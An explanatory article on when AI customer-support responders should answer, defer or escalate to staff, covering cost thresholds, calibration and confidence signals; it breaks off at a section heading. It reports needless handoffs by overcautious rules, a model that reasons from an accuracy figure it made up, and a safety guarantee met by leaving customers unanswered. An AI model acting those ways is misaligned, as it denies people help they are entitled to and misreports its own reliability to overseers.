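# Handoff rules between AI responders and human staff in high-volume support

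## What a handoff rule decides

Many organizations, including companies, universities, public agencies and volunteer-run online communities, now use an AI responder to answer customer support questions directly, without a person approving each answer. The responder is usually a large language model (software trained on very large amounts of text to generate text) with access to the organization's help articles and often to customer records. Human staff handle the questions it can't or shouldn't settle.

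A handoff happens when the AI passes a question or conversation to human staff. A handoff rule determines when the AI does this and what it does otherwise. Part of the rule may be ordinary code (every refund above $200 goes to a person), part may be in the model's written instructions, and part may be a cutoff on a measure of the model's confidence. Whatever its form, the rule amounts to comparing the expected loss from a wrong answer with the cost of having a person handle the question. An organization that never wrote down a rule still has one, because its software handles every incoming message in some way.

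### Extent of use in 2026

The most useful official figures are in Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026). In a survey that spring, 19.2% of Canadian businesses reported using AI to produce goods or deliver services over the previous twelve months, and 28.2% of those users had virtual agents or chatbots. So about 5.4% of all businesses had them, up from 3.0% a year earlier by the same calculation. Among businesses with at least 100 employees, the figure is 14%. Large organizations receive most of the questions, so the share of questions that go to a chatbot is probably well above the share of businesses that run one. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at 19.8% of American businesses in early May 2026, but that includes use in any business function, not just customer service.

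The AI's share of the work can be much larger at some organizations. Airbnb's AI resolved about 40% of support issues without a person in the third quarter of 2026, according to analysts quoted in Morningstar's *Airbnb AI Products Gain Traction, Cut Costs* (2026). At the US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, automated systems took nearly 2.9 million calls a month in fiscal year 2025, up from about 300,000 the year before. Fox News reported those numbers from an inspector general's audit, and some of that automation may not be AI. AARP, an organization for older Americans, gives a lower count for September 2025, at 1.6 million of about 5.1 million calls.

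Customers report less change than businesses do. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March and found that their use of company chatbots was statistically unchanged since 2022, but their use of outside AI tools for service problems had nearly doubled in a year.

### One question from arrival to closure

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop asking for a refund on a kettle with a cracked lid, but the return period ended last week. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a working support system in enough detail to follow such a message through it.

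A language model first reads the message and the recent conversation, assigns the message to one of seven intent categories, and rewrites it as a search query. If company policy blocks a request, the system can settle it at this stage, without a search.

For the kettle, two searches then run at the same time. One covers the shop's help articles, by keyword and by similarity of meaning, and pools up to 50 candidates. The other reads permitted fields of the customer's record, such as the order date, and checks them against the company's rules. A ranking model orders the candidate articles, and a language model chooses among the best of them. Engineers use the term retrieval-augmented generation for this method, in which the model answers from documents it has just looked up instead of from memory.

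In a diagnostic test on 309 past queries, most of the failures occurred when the system had found the correct article but chosen a different one. The correct article was among the top 50 candidates for 97% of queries but ranked first for only 42%. Reordering the candidates raised the latter figure to 56%. The language model, reading the top 20 together, picked the correct article for 81%.

The model in this system then decides whether to answer, ask the customer for more information, or hand off. Ordinary code limits this choice. Counters stop the model from repeatedly asking for clarification, and a customer's mention of a human agent is not enough to trigger a transfer, which also depends on the state of the conversation. The system produces the reply from the chosen article only after the model has decided.

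The order of these steps affects what the rule can catch. *ShopEase* (2026), a research design for shop support, also places its escalation step before the response, and adds a "reflection" step after it. A rule that runs before drafting avoids writing replies that won't be sent, but it can use only the question and the documents. Only a check after drafting can catch a bad sentence in the reply.

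If the kettle question goes to staff in Wu and colleagues' system, the person who picks it up sees the message, the necessary context, the AI's attempted reply and the candidate articles. A refund may then need several more steps. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for recording joint work by people and AI systems, gives an invented but plausible refund case. The AI retrieves the order history, drafts a reply and proposes a credit above its limit. A reviewer edits the wording, changes the amount and records why. The new amount exceeds the reviewer's own limit, so a second reviewer has to agree before another AI agent issues the credit. The question has passed between AI and staff more than once, so neither "the AI answered it" nor "a person answered it" would describe it well.

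The organization can also learn from a case when it closes. In Wu and colleagues' system, staff mark which help article, if any, would have solved the customer's problem. Engineers use those marks to retrain the ranking model or fill gaps in the articles, and they replay old conversations to test each change before it goes live.

### What the AI can do with a question

Few support systems offer every option. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank, which has more than 100 million users, has its AI handle questions alone and fall back to people when confidence is low. Support systems in general have seven options, shown here with examples from the same imaginary shop.

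| Option | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The AI replies, and nobody reviews the reply first | A customer asks where her parcel is; the AI looks up the tracking record and gives the delivery date |
| Ask a clarifying question | The AI requests a missing fact before committing itself | A customer writes "it doesn't work"; the AI asks which product he means |
| Draft for staff | The AI writes a reply, and a person edits, sends or discards it | A wedding present came late; the AI drafts an apology and a staff member decides on compensation |
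| Defer | The AI passes the question on before answering | A customer reports that a heater caught fire; the first substantive reply comes from a person |
| Escalate | The AI passes on a conversation in which it has already taken part | Two suggested fixes fail to revive a coffee machine; the AI transfers the chat |
| Refuse | The AI declines, and the matter ends there | Someone asks for another customer's home address |
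| Stay silent | The AI posts nothing | On the shop's forum, one customer asks another how she likes her toaster |

Deferring and escalating both pass the customer to a person, but after an escalation the customer may already have followed bad advice or be annoyed, and someone has to read the transcript. Refusing and deferring can look alike to the customer for a minute or two, since in both cases the AI doesn't give her what she asked for, but nobody picks up a refused request. A system that refuses where it should defer therefore leaves a legitimate problem with no one working on it.

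Clarifying questions do less harm than wrong answers, but they still take the customer's time. Wu and colleagues treat an unnecessary question as a mistake, and when staff flag one, it can serve as a "rejected" example for later training.

Drafting also has variants. In one of Shahid and colleagues' invented cases, an AI drafts every reply for the founder of a small software company, who approves it, edits it or takes the case further. In another, the AI stops partway through a draft to ask a staff member a single question, "refund or replacement?", then continues. This takes far less staff attention than handing over the whole case.

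Silence is the hardest option to interpret from outside. A forum post without a reply might mean that the AI judged it had nothing useful to add, that it alerted a moderator, or that the server crashed. Shahid and colleagues make it a design requirement that records distinguish a deliberate decision not to act from silence, a timeout or a failure. Without such records, an organization can't tell whether the AI chose not to reply or malfunctioned, or whether anyone is dealing with the question.

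### Where the answer appears

In a private chat or email exchange, only one person reads the answer. A wrong answer misleads only that person, and no bystander can point out the mistake.

In a shared channel, such as a public forum, a community chat server or a course discussion board, people other than the asker read the AI's answer and may act on it, so an error can mislead them too. But a knowledgeable reader may correct the error, or may have been about to answer the question herself. Staying silent is therefore worth considering in a shared channel, unlike in a private chat, where the customer is waiting and only the AI or the staff can reply.

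A help page, or a bot that gives every asker the same stored answer, repeats an error until somebody edits the source. Private conversations can have this problem too when they all rely on the same faulty document. In Shahid and colleagues' case of the software founder, a customer disputes a charge because the AI misquoted the refund policy. The founder checks the records and finds the same wrong policy in seven other tickets. No customer could have noticed the pattern, since each saw only one ticket.

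### Why volume matters

If an organization receives 10,000 questions a day and an AI answers all of them with 99% accuracy, it gives 100 wrong answers a day, or 36,500 a year. A human expert with the same error rate who handled 50 questions a day would make a mistake every other day, and a supervisor could discuss each one with her. Nobody can do that with 100 mistakes a day, and most of them will not be labeled as errors.

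AI agents can reach 99% accuracy on some measures. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026) tested an agent on 132 real support cases, and an AI judge rated its guidance equivalent to human-approved guidance in all but one (99.2%). At that rate, 10,000 questions a day would produce about 76 misses. Because the sample is small, the true miss rate could be as high as 4%, or 400 a day.

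Other systems in use do less well. When Wu and colleagues reviewed samples of live conversations, their system reached 89.52% accuracy, against 79.00% for the simpler one it replaced. At 10,000 conversations a day, the better system would still make mistakes in about 1,050. Accuracy also depends on whether one counts replies or whole conversations. In an early development test on 200 conversations, 89.8% of the replies were correct but only 79.0% of the conversations were, because one bad reply makes the whole conversation count as wrong. A vendor's per-reply figure can therefore be correct even if a manager finds more dissatisfied customers than it suggests.

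### The two opposite failures

A handoff rule can fail by letting the AI answer when the question needed a person. KFF Health News reported the case of John McGing, a former Social Security employee who called the agency on behalf of his son to ask how to prevent overpayments that the government might later claw back. Whatever he said, the phone bot gave him canned answers to generic questions, and pressing keys did nothing. He got through to an agent when the bot, in his words, "glitched or whatever". AARP says callers can try to get past the bot by saying "agent", but this relies on the caller to notice that the question needs a person.

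The opposite failure is to hand off a case the AI could have settled. The customer waits for a reply she could have had at once, and a staff member spends time that another customer needed. That lost time matters at an agency short of staff. The audit of Social Security's phone service found that about 25 million calls in fiscal year 2025 ended without the caller receiving any service.

The 132-case test shows how easily a cautious rule can produce needless handoffs. Besides judging the AI's guidance, its designers checked whether the passages the AI quoted were enough on their own to reconstruct the correct procedure. They were in 83.3% of cases, but not in the other 22. A rule that handed off every case with insufficient quotations, which the paper does not propose, would send those 22 cases to staff, though the guidance was wrong in at most one of them. At the same rates, 10,000 questions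 a day would lead to nearly 1,700 handoffs and catch at most 76 errors.

Needless handoffs are also easier to notice than wrong answers. A staff member who receives a needless handoff and sees the right article among the candidates can tell that the AI had the information to answer. A wrong answer that the customer believes may go unnoticed until she misses a deadline or disputes a charge. Organizations that review only what reaches staff will therefore see many needless handoffs but few wrong answers, and may loosen the rule when they should tighten it.

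With a given AI, reducing one failure usually means accepting more of the other. Gupta and colleagues describe this trade-off at Nubank using the self-service rate, which is the share of support needs resolved without a person, and a satisfaction score based on how likely customers say they are to recommend the service. A company can usually raise overall satisfaction by transferring hard cases and frustrated customers straight to staff, but this lowers the self-service rate. Improving the AI can raise both measures. When Nubank tested a new version of its card-delivery agent against earlier ones, satisfaction with the AI rose by 37 percentage points and the self-service rate by 29.

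## The cost threshold for answering or deferring

How far to trade one failure against the other depends on what each costs. Suppose an AI responder has an answer ready, and p is the probability that the answer is right. If the AI sends it, the organization expects to lose (1 − p) × error cost. If the AI defers, the organization pays the handoff cost instead. Assume for the moment that staff always answer correctly and that a correct answer from the AI costs nothing. The AI should then answer whenever

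(1 − p) × error cost < handoff cost

or, rearranged, whenever

p > 1 − (handoff cost / error cost).

The right-hand side is the threshold. Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If an error costs ten times as much as a handoff, the threshold is 0.90. If an error costs less than a handoff, the threshold is below zero and the AI should answer even when it is guessing. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that when the estimates of p are calibrated, every other threshold gives a higher expected cost.

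According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), C. K. Chow derived the rule in 1957 for machines that recognize printed characters. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) shows how the error rate changes as the machine rejects more cases. Engineers still use the name "Chow's rule," and they say a system that may decline to answer has a "reject option."

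Correct answers can have a cost too. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives a version of Chow's rule that subtracts this cost from the costs of a handoff and a wrong answer before dividing the first by the second. If each AI reply uses $0.50 of computing, a handoff costs $5 and a wrong reply costs $50.50 in all, the threshold is 1 − 4.50/50 = 0.91. This applies only if a handoff saves the $0.50. If the AI has to draft a reply before anyone can judge its confidence, the money is spent either way and the threshold goes back to 0.90.

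### An example with 10,000 questions a day

Suppose the online shop that sold the cracked kettle receives 10,000 questions a day. A handoff costs the shop $5, or ten minutes of staff time at $30 an hour. A wrong answer costs $50 on average, counting refunds, repeat contacts and lost customers. The threshold is therefore 1 − 5/50 = 0.90. The shop's engineers have sorted the questions into five bands by the AI's confidence and checked how often the AI is right in each. (All these figures are invented.)

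| AI accuracy in the band | Questions a day | Wrong answers if the AI answers | Expected loss per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 3,000 | 15 | $0.25 |
| 96.5% | 3,000 | 105 | $1.75 |
| 92% | 2,000 | 160 | $4.00 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 200 | $10.00 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 500 | $25.00 |

In the top three bands the expected loss per answer is below $5, so the AI should answer those 8,000 questions and defer the other 2,000. Coverage is then 80%, and 280 of the 8,000 answers are wrong, a selective risk of 3.5%. The errors cost $14,000 a day and the handoffs $10,000, for a total of $24,000, which is less than at any other cutoff between bands.

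| What the AI answers | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0 | – | $50,000 |
| The 99.5% band only | 30% | 15 | 0.5% | $35,750 |
| Bands at 96.5% and above | 60% | 120 | 2.0% | $26,000 |
| Bands at 92% and above | 80% | 280 | 3.5% | $24,000 |
| Bands at 80% and above | 90% | 480 | 5.3% | $29,000 |
| Everything | 100% | 980 | 9.8% | $49,000 |

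The threshold applies to each question separately, not to the AI's average accuracy. If the AI answered everything, it would be right 90.2% of the time, but only because the easy questions raise the average. The 2,000 hardest questions would produce 700 of the 980 errors, and the shop would pay $25,000 a day more than it has to. A manager who compared the average with the 0.90 threshold might wrongly conclude that the shop needs no handoffs.

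### Errors in the confidence estimate

Nobody knows p exactly when a question arrives, so the rule has to use an estimate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju analyze the simplest kind of error, a constant bias. If the estimate is always too high by some amount, the AI in effect applies a threshold that is too low by the same amount. Expected cost rises with the size of the bias, whether the estimate is too high or too low.

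In the shop, an AI that overstated its accuracy by 12 points would rate its 80% answers at 92% and send them, which would add $5,000 a day. An AI that understated its accuracy by 3 points would rate its 92% answers at 89% and defer them, which would add $2,000. Because the example has only five bands, some biases, such as overstating by 5 points, would not change any decision. Accuracy varies more smoothly across real questions, so almost any bias adds some cost.

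The cost of a mistaken estimate depends on how far the question lies from the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule uses only the side of the threshold on which p falls, so the shop sends an answer whether it is 97% or 99.9% likely to be right. Mistakes close to the threshold cost little. Sending an answer that is 88% likely to be right costs $6 on average, only $1 more than a handoff. The loss is much larger when an answer is estimated to be 95% likely to be right but the true figure is 50%, since sending it costs $20 more on average than a handoff.

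A constant bias is also easy to correct once someone has measured it, because the shop can move its cutoff by the same amount. Real errors are less uniform, and whether a language model overstates or understates its accuracy depends on the model and the subject. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns against using Chow's rule unmodified when the confidence scores are estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposed a separate cutoff for each class of cases. If the shop's AI overstated its accuracy by 5 points on billing and understated it by 3 on deliveries, the shop would need a cutoff of 0.95 for billing and 0.87 for deliveries.

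A language model that decides whether to hand off also applies a threshold, though perhaps one that nobody chose. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this threshold in eight models, using predictions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. They told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was in such cases. The model then made a prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini would escalate half the time when the accuracy was 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano when it was 91%. So GPT-5-mini acted as if an error cost about twice as much as a handoff, and GPT-5-nano as if it cost eleven times as much.

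Stating the costs in the prompt can help. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating, and let it reason for longer, its share of correct choices rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. *I-CALM* (2026), a prompting method for factual questions, also includes payoffs for answering and abstaining in the prompt, and these changed how readily models answered. Training worked better. After DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on worked examples of the cost calculation, it chose correctly almost every time, even on a type of decision absent from its training. When they removed the sentence that gave the accuracy, its score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, using an accuracy figure it had made up. An organization can do that arithmetic in ordinary code, but estimating the accuracy is harder.

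### Risk, coverage and targets

Plotting selective risk against coverage, as in the last table, gives a risk–coverage curve. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, drew such curves for image classifiers that could decline to label a picture. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one classifier could label only 23% of the pictures at an error rate of 2%, 60% at 10%, and 91% at 25%. A better classifier, or a better measure of confidence, gives lower risk at the same coverage.

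Drawing the curve requires only confidence scores that rank the questions from safest to riskiest. The scores don't have to be calibrated, or even be probabilities. Applying the cost rule also requires finding the score at which accuracy crosses the threshold.

Geifman and El-Yaniv set a target for selective risk instead of specifying costs, which they consider hard in many applications, such as a car's autopilot handing control back to the driver. An organization could also fix the coverage it wants and minimize risk at that level. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that specifying costs, targeting risk and fixing coverage all lead to the same kind of rule. The system answers when its expected loss on a case is below a cutoff, declines when it is above, and may have to choose at random when it is exactly at the cutoff.

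The approaches can still lead to different cutoffs. Suppose the shop's manager sets a target of at most 4% wrong answers. The top three bands have a selective risk of 3.5%, so the AI can also answer 250 questions picked at random from the 80% band. That raises coverage and brings the risk to exactly 4% (330 errors in 8,250 answers). It also costs the shop an extra $1,250 a day, because each of those answers has an expected loss of $10 and a handoff costs $5. The target makes sense only if a handoff actually costs $10 or an error costs only $25. Any such target implies a cost for errors relative to handoffs, which is worth calculating.

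### Choosing a cutoff from past questions

The shop can measure its AI's accuracy only by checking answers to past questions, and the AI may happen to do better on that sample than it does overall. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a way to allow for this. The shop sets aside a sample of questions not used to build the system, has the AI answer them all, and marks each answer right or wrong. For each candidate cutoff, it then calculates an upper confidence bound, a figure that the true error rate is unlikely to exceed. It picks the cutoff with the highest coverage among those that keep the bound within the target.

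Suppose staff check 1,000 questions and the results match the bands exactly. The top three bands contain 800 questions with 28 wrong answers, or 3.5%. The shop wants to be 95% sure that its selective risk is at most 5%. Because it is testing five cutoffs, it has to split its 5% chance of being wrong among them, 1% each. The exact bound for 28 errors in 800 answers is then about 5.3%, which is too high. For the top two bands, with 12 errors in 600 answers, the bound is about 3.8%. The shop therefore has to accept 60% coverage, and its caution costs $2,000 a day. If it checked 2,000 questions and found the same error rates, the bound for the top three bands would fall to about 4.7%, and the AI could answer 80%. Checking another 1,000 answers would probably pay for itself within days.

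Geifman and El-Yaniv used a similar procedure on images, and the bounds held on new pictures of the same kind. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, they set a maximum error rate of 1% with 99.9% confidence. The classifier labeled 78.6% of the new pictures and got 0.92% of those wrong.

Dong and Shinnou's proof doesn't cover the algorithm printed in their paper. The proof requires the candidate cutoffs to be fixed in advance and the allowance for error to be divided among them, but the algorithm tests every score observed in the sample as a cutoff and applies the full allowance to each.

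Conformal methods can also provide a guarantee. They use held-out examples to set a cutoff and need no assumptions about how the model works inside. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that a common version, conformal risk control, requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the cutoff moves. Selective risk doesn't meet this requirement. Loosening the cutoff may let in ten correct answers, which lowers the error rate, and then a wrong one, which raises it.

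Choosing the loosest cutoff that looks safe on a sample can break the guarantee even when the questions stay the same. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) construct an exact counterexample in which this earlier method's true error rate exceeds the target. One intuitive reason is that trying many cutoffs gives more chances for one to pass by luck. Their correction starts from a strict cutoff, uses a separate sample to certify that it is safe, and permits only limited loosening from there, with little or none when the strict cutoff has little margin to spare. The guarantee is for the average over many calibrations, so a particular cutoff may still miss the target.

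### When the questions change

These guarantees assume that past and future questions are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mix and that their order carries no information. This assumption often fails in customer support. Suppose the shop changes its returns policy and forgets to update the help articles. The AI's confidence stays the same, but its accuracy in the 96.5% band drops to 85%. The AI should now defer questions in that band, but under the old cutoff it still answers them, and the shop can't detect the problem from the original calibration. Errors rise from 280 to 625 a day, selective risk reaches 7.8% and the daily cost rises to $41,250.

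Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested this kind of failure in systems that answer from supplied documents, as most support systems do. The method they studied splits an answer into separate claims, scores each claim and deletes those below a cutoff. When they set the cutoff using claims written by a different model, the share of answers free of false claims could fall below the guaranteed level, most clearly on mathematics problems. This share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones.

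Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration sample restored the promised level, but it made the cutoff so strict that many more answers came out empty. The method counts an empty answer as free of errors. For the shop, this would mean that the guarantee held because the AI left more customers without an answer.

A calibrated cutoff can become less reliable even when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models with different settings for temperature, which controls how random the output is, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Changing these settings after calibration made the system less reliable than its calibration suggested. An engineer who switches to a cheaper version of the same model therefore needs to check the cutoff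 again.

One response is to keep adjusting the cutoff as feedback comes in. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) compares methods on streams of 30,000 questions that switch once or repeatedly between two collections. In customer support, this feedback is patchy because wrong answers often go unnoticed.

### When staff make mistakes too

The calculation so far assumes that the shop's staff never make mistakes. If they are wrong on 4% of the questions they receive, each handoff costs $5 plus 4% of $50, or $7 on average, and the threshold falls to 1 − 7/50 = 0.86. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) also writes the cost of deferring as a fixed charge plus a penalty when the expert errs.

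No band lies between 0.86 and 0.90, so the AI still answers the same 8,000 questions. Staff now make 80 errors on the 2,000 questions they handle, and the daily cost rises to $28,000. Deferring everything would cost $70,000, compared with $49,000 for letting the AI answer everything.

A handoff is worth its cost only if staff are more accurate than the AI by at least the ratio of handoff cost to error cost, which in the shop is ten percentage points. The relevant figure is staff accuracy on the questions the AI would hand over, which are often hard for people too. If staff are wrong on 15% of the questions in the 80% band, a handoff there costs $12.50 and an AI answer $10, so the AI should answer. Staff could be wrong that often in this band and still average a 4% error rate across all questions.

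*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) calls this approach learning to defer. It gives the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas that lack pigment. A model with an ordinary reject option would pass those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain prediction. The paper shows that the ordinary reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which the person's expected loss is the same on every question.

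Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a way to train a model to either answer or defer to a person. When handoffs cost nothing, the best rule is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. Their method adds "defer" as one more possible output and trains everything together, instead of training the model first and comparing its accuracy with a separate estimate of the person's. The model can then use its limited capacity on cases the person finds hard rather than on those the person would get right anyway.

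They tested the idea on photographs, using a simulated person who made mistakes like those of real annotators and was right 95.2% of the time. The combined system was right on 96.3% of the pictures and labeled about 52% of them without the person. The method that compared separate confidence estimates was right on 95.1%, slightly less often than the person alone, but it labeled 79% of the pictures without the person.

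Which of the two methods is better depends on the cost of a handoff, which was zero in this experiment. At the shop's prices, the jointly trained system would cost $4.27 per picture and the confidence comparison $3.48, because the confidence comparison needs far fewer handoffs. Joint training would be cheaper only if a handoff cost less than about 4% as much as an error. Mozannar and Sontag's method can include a charge for each handoff, and a system trained with that charge might do better.

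Adding accurate people can make a system less fair. In another of their experiments, a classifier wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English as offensive or hateful at a rate about 23 percentage points higher than for other tweets. The researchers then added a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet, and deferred to that reviewer by comparing confidence. The gap for the whole system grew to about 45 points. Testing the AI and the staff separately could miss such an effect, so a support organization would have to measure errors for different groups of customers after the handoff rule is in place.

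Learning to defer also requires staff answers to a sample of questions, each marked right or wrong, which support organizations may not have. Later research, including works cited in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), extends the approach to cover several experts with different strengths, limits on their workload, and question answering with language models.

### Unequal costs, unknown costs and limited staff

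The shop's error cost of $50 is an average over different kinds of mistakes. A wrong answer about opening hours might cost $10, which gives a threshold of 0.50. A wrong answer about whether a damaged heater is safe to use might cost $5,000, which gives a threshold of 0.999. If a question like that falls in the 99.5% band, the expected loss from answering is $25, and the AI should hand it off even though that is its highest confidence band. Confidence alone can't identify such questions. The error cost also grows when many people read the same answer.

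The costs are hard to determine. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list the assumption that costs are known and fixed among the limitations of their model. In their 2025 survey, *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana write that the cost of abstaining depends heavily on context. But a rough estimate may be good enough. If a handoff costs $5, answering the top three bands is the best choice for any error cost between $25 and $62.50.

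Outside that range, underestimating the error cost can be the more expensive mistake. If an error really costs $100, the shop should answer only the top two bands, and answering three loses it $6,000 a day. If an error really costs $20, the shop should answer four bands, and answering only three loses it $1,000 a day. An organization unsure of its error cost can run this calculation for a low and a high estimate before debating the exact number.

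The formula also assumes that staff can take every question the AI defers. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* covers the case where they can't and the organization has to cap handoffs. Suppose the shop's staff can handle only 1,500 questions a day instead of 2,000. The AI then has to answer 500 questions that it should have deferred. If it takes them all from the 80% band, the daily cost rises from $24,000 to $26,500. If it takes them at random from the two lowest bands, the cost rises to $30,250. So the shop should lower its threshold to 0.80, as if a handoff cost $10, and save its staff for the questions the AI handles worst. A fixed daily cap is a simplification, because questions arrive unevenly and customers wait in queues.

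## How the AI estimates that it may be wrong

The fewer questions staff can take, the more it matters that the AI hands over the right ones. To choose them, the software needs an estimate of p for each question. The estimate can come from the probabilities the model computes while writing, a number the model includes in its output, repeated attempts at the same question, the documents retrieved for that question, or a second model.

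A useful signal scores right answers higher than wrong ones. For the cost rule, the scores should also match the AI's accuracy. A signal can do either without the other. If the shop's AI reported its average accuracy, 90.2%, as its confidence on every question, it would be perfectly calibrated but would never hand anything off. An AI that reported 60% on every right answer and 50% on every wrong one would be badly calibrated, yet a 55% cutoff would hand off every wrong answer and keep every right one. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing which questions to answer.

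Researchers usually measure calibration by expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. They measure ranking by the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Lower values are better on both measures.

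### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the answer is a single token, such as "yes" or "no", its probability can serve as the confidence score. This requires almost no extra computation, since the model computes the probability anyway.

Token probabilities can work very well as a measure of confidence when the model chooses from a fixed list. *LoMASA* (2026) describes an assistant that prepares price quotes for business customers and bases its confidence on the probabilities of its options. Its confidence was off by an average of 1.6 percentage points (an ECE of 0.016). When the same model stated its confidence instead, the average gap was 12.5 points. An overstatement of that size was enough to make the shop send out its 80% answers. The token probabilities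 also ranked errors better, with an AURC of 0.092 against 0.152.

Free text is harder to score. Suppose a reply has 40 tokens, each with a probability of 0.98. Multiplying them gives 0.45, and a longer reply would score even lower, however accurate it was. Averaging the token probabilities removes the penalty for length but can hide the one token that matters. In "You can return the kettle within 30 days", an uncertain "30" barely lowers the average if the other words have high probabilities. The probability is also split among the many ways the model could phrase the same fact.

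Most deployed models don't expose their token probabilities, according to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), so a company that rents a model may need another way to estimate whether an answer is wrong.

### Stated confidence

Developers can prompt any model to give a percentage for its confidence along with its answer, using only a few extra tokens, but the percentage often barely varies. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained only to answer correctly. Its average stated confidence was 1.00 on right answers and 0.98 on wrong ones, a difference too small for a cutoff to separate them well.

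*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes an experiment in which models answered questions, stated their confidence and later chose whether to commit to the answer or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that choice much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. When the researchers removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with calibrated token probabilities, the rest still predicted commitment but predicted correctness hardly better than chance. So if the shop asks its AI for a confidence score and also lets the AI decide about handoffs, it is probably counting much the same judgment twice.

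Studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is the better signal. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the better signal can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers are identical. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence also depends on how the prompt asks for it. An engineer who rewords the prompt should therefore check the cutoff again.

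### Agreement among repeated samples

Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Software can ask the question ten times and count how many answers agree. If nine of the ten answers give the return period as 30 days, agreement is 90%. With free text, the software also has to group the answers that mean the same thing. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread across those groups.

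*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* found that agreement among repeated samples separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well as stated confidence did, but took about ten times as much computing. If each reply costs a cent, nine extra replies add nine cents per question. Turning a wrong answer into a handoff saves the shop $45, so the extra replies break even if they do this once in every 500 questions, not counting the cost of any needless handoffs they cause.

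But a model can repeat the same mistake. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On one of the two test sets, GPQA Diamond, which has four-option graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of the full-size GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases, so dropping the cases with low agreement improved accuracy by only four points.

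Agreement was more useful for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini when it reasoned step by step. Its majority answer was wrong in 42% of all cases but in 28% of those with high agreement. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and most support questions are much easier than these, so these error rates are a poor guide to the shop's. With any model or question, though, repeated sampling can catch only errors that vary from one attempt to the next.

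### Strength of the retrieved evidence

A system that looks up help articles also gets a score for how closely each one matches the question. Getting this score takes no extra computation because it is already part of the search. A low top score suggests that no article covers the question.

A high retrieval score is less informative than a low one, because it may mean only that the article is on the same topic. If a customer reports a kettle with a cracked lid, an article on returns will match closely even if it doesn't cover faulty goods. In Wu and colleagues' diagnostic test, the top-ranked article was correct for only 42% of queries, so a rule that trusted the top match would often have relied on the wrong article. A stricter method is to check whether the retrieved passages support each statement in the draft, but this takes another model call and can cause many needless handoffs.

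Past cases can be more useful than articles for deciding when to escalate. When the system in *LoMASA* retrieved eight similar past cases, its accuracy in deciding whether to escalate rose from 71.6% to 89.7%, while its accuracy on quoting decisions stayed at about 80%. Escalation decisions likely improved partly because the past cases showed which requests had needed a person. Support organizations already have such records in their handoff logs.

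### A second model that checks the answer

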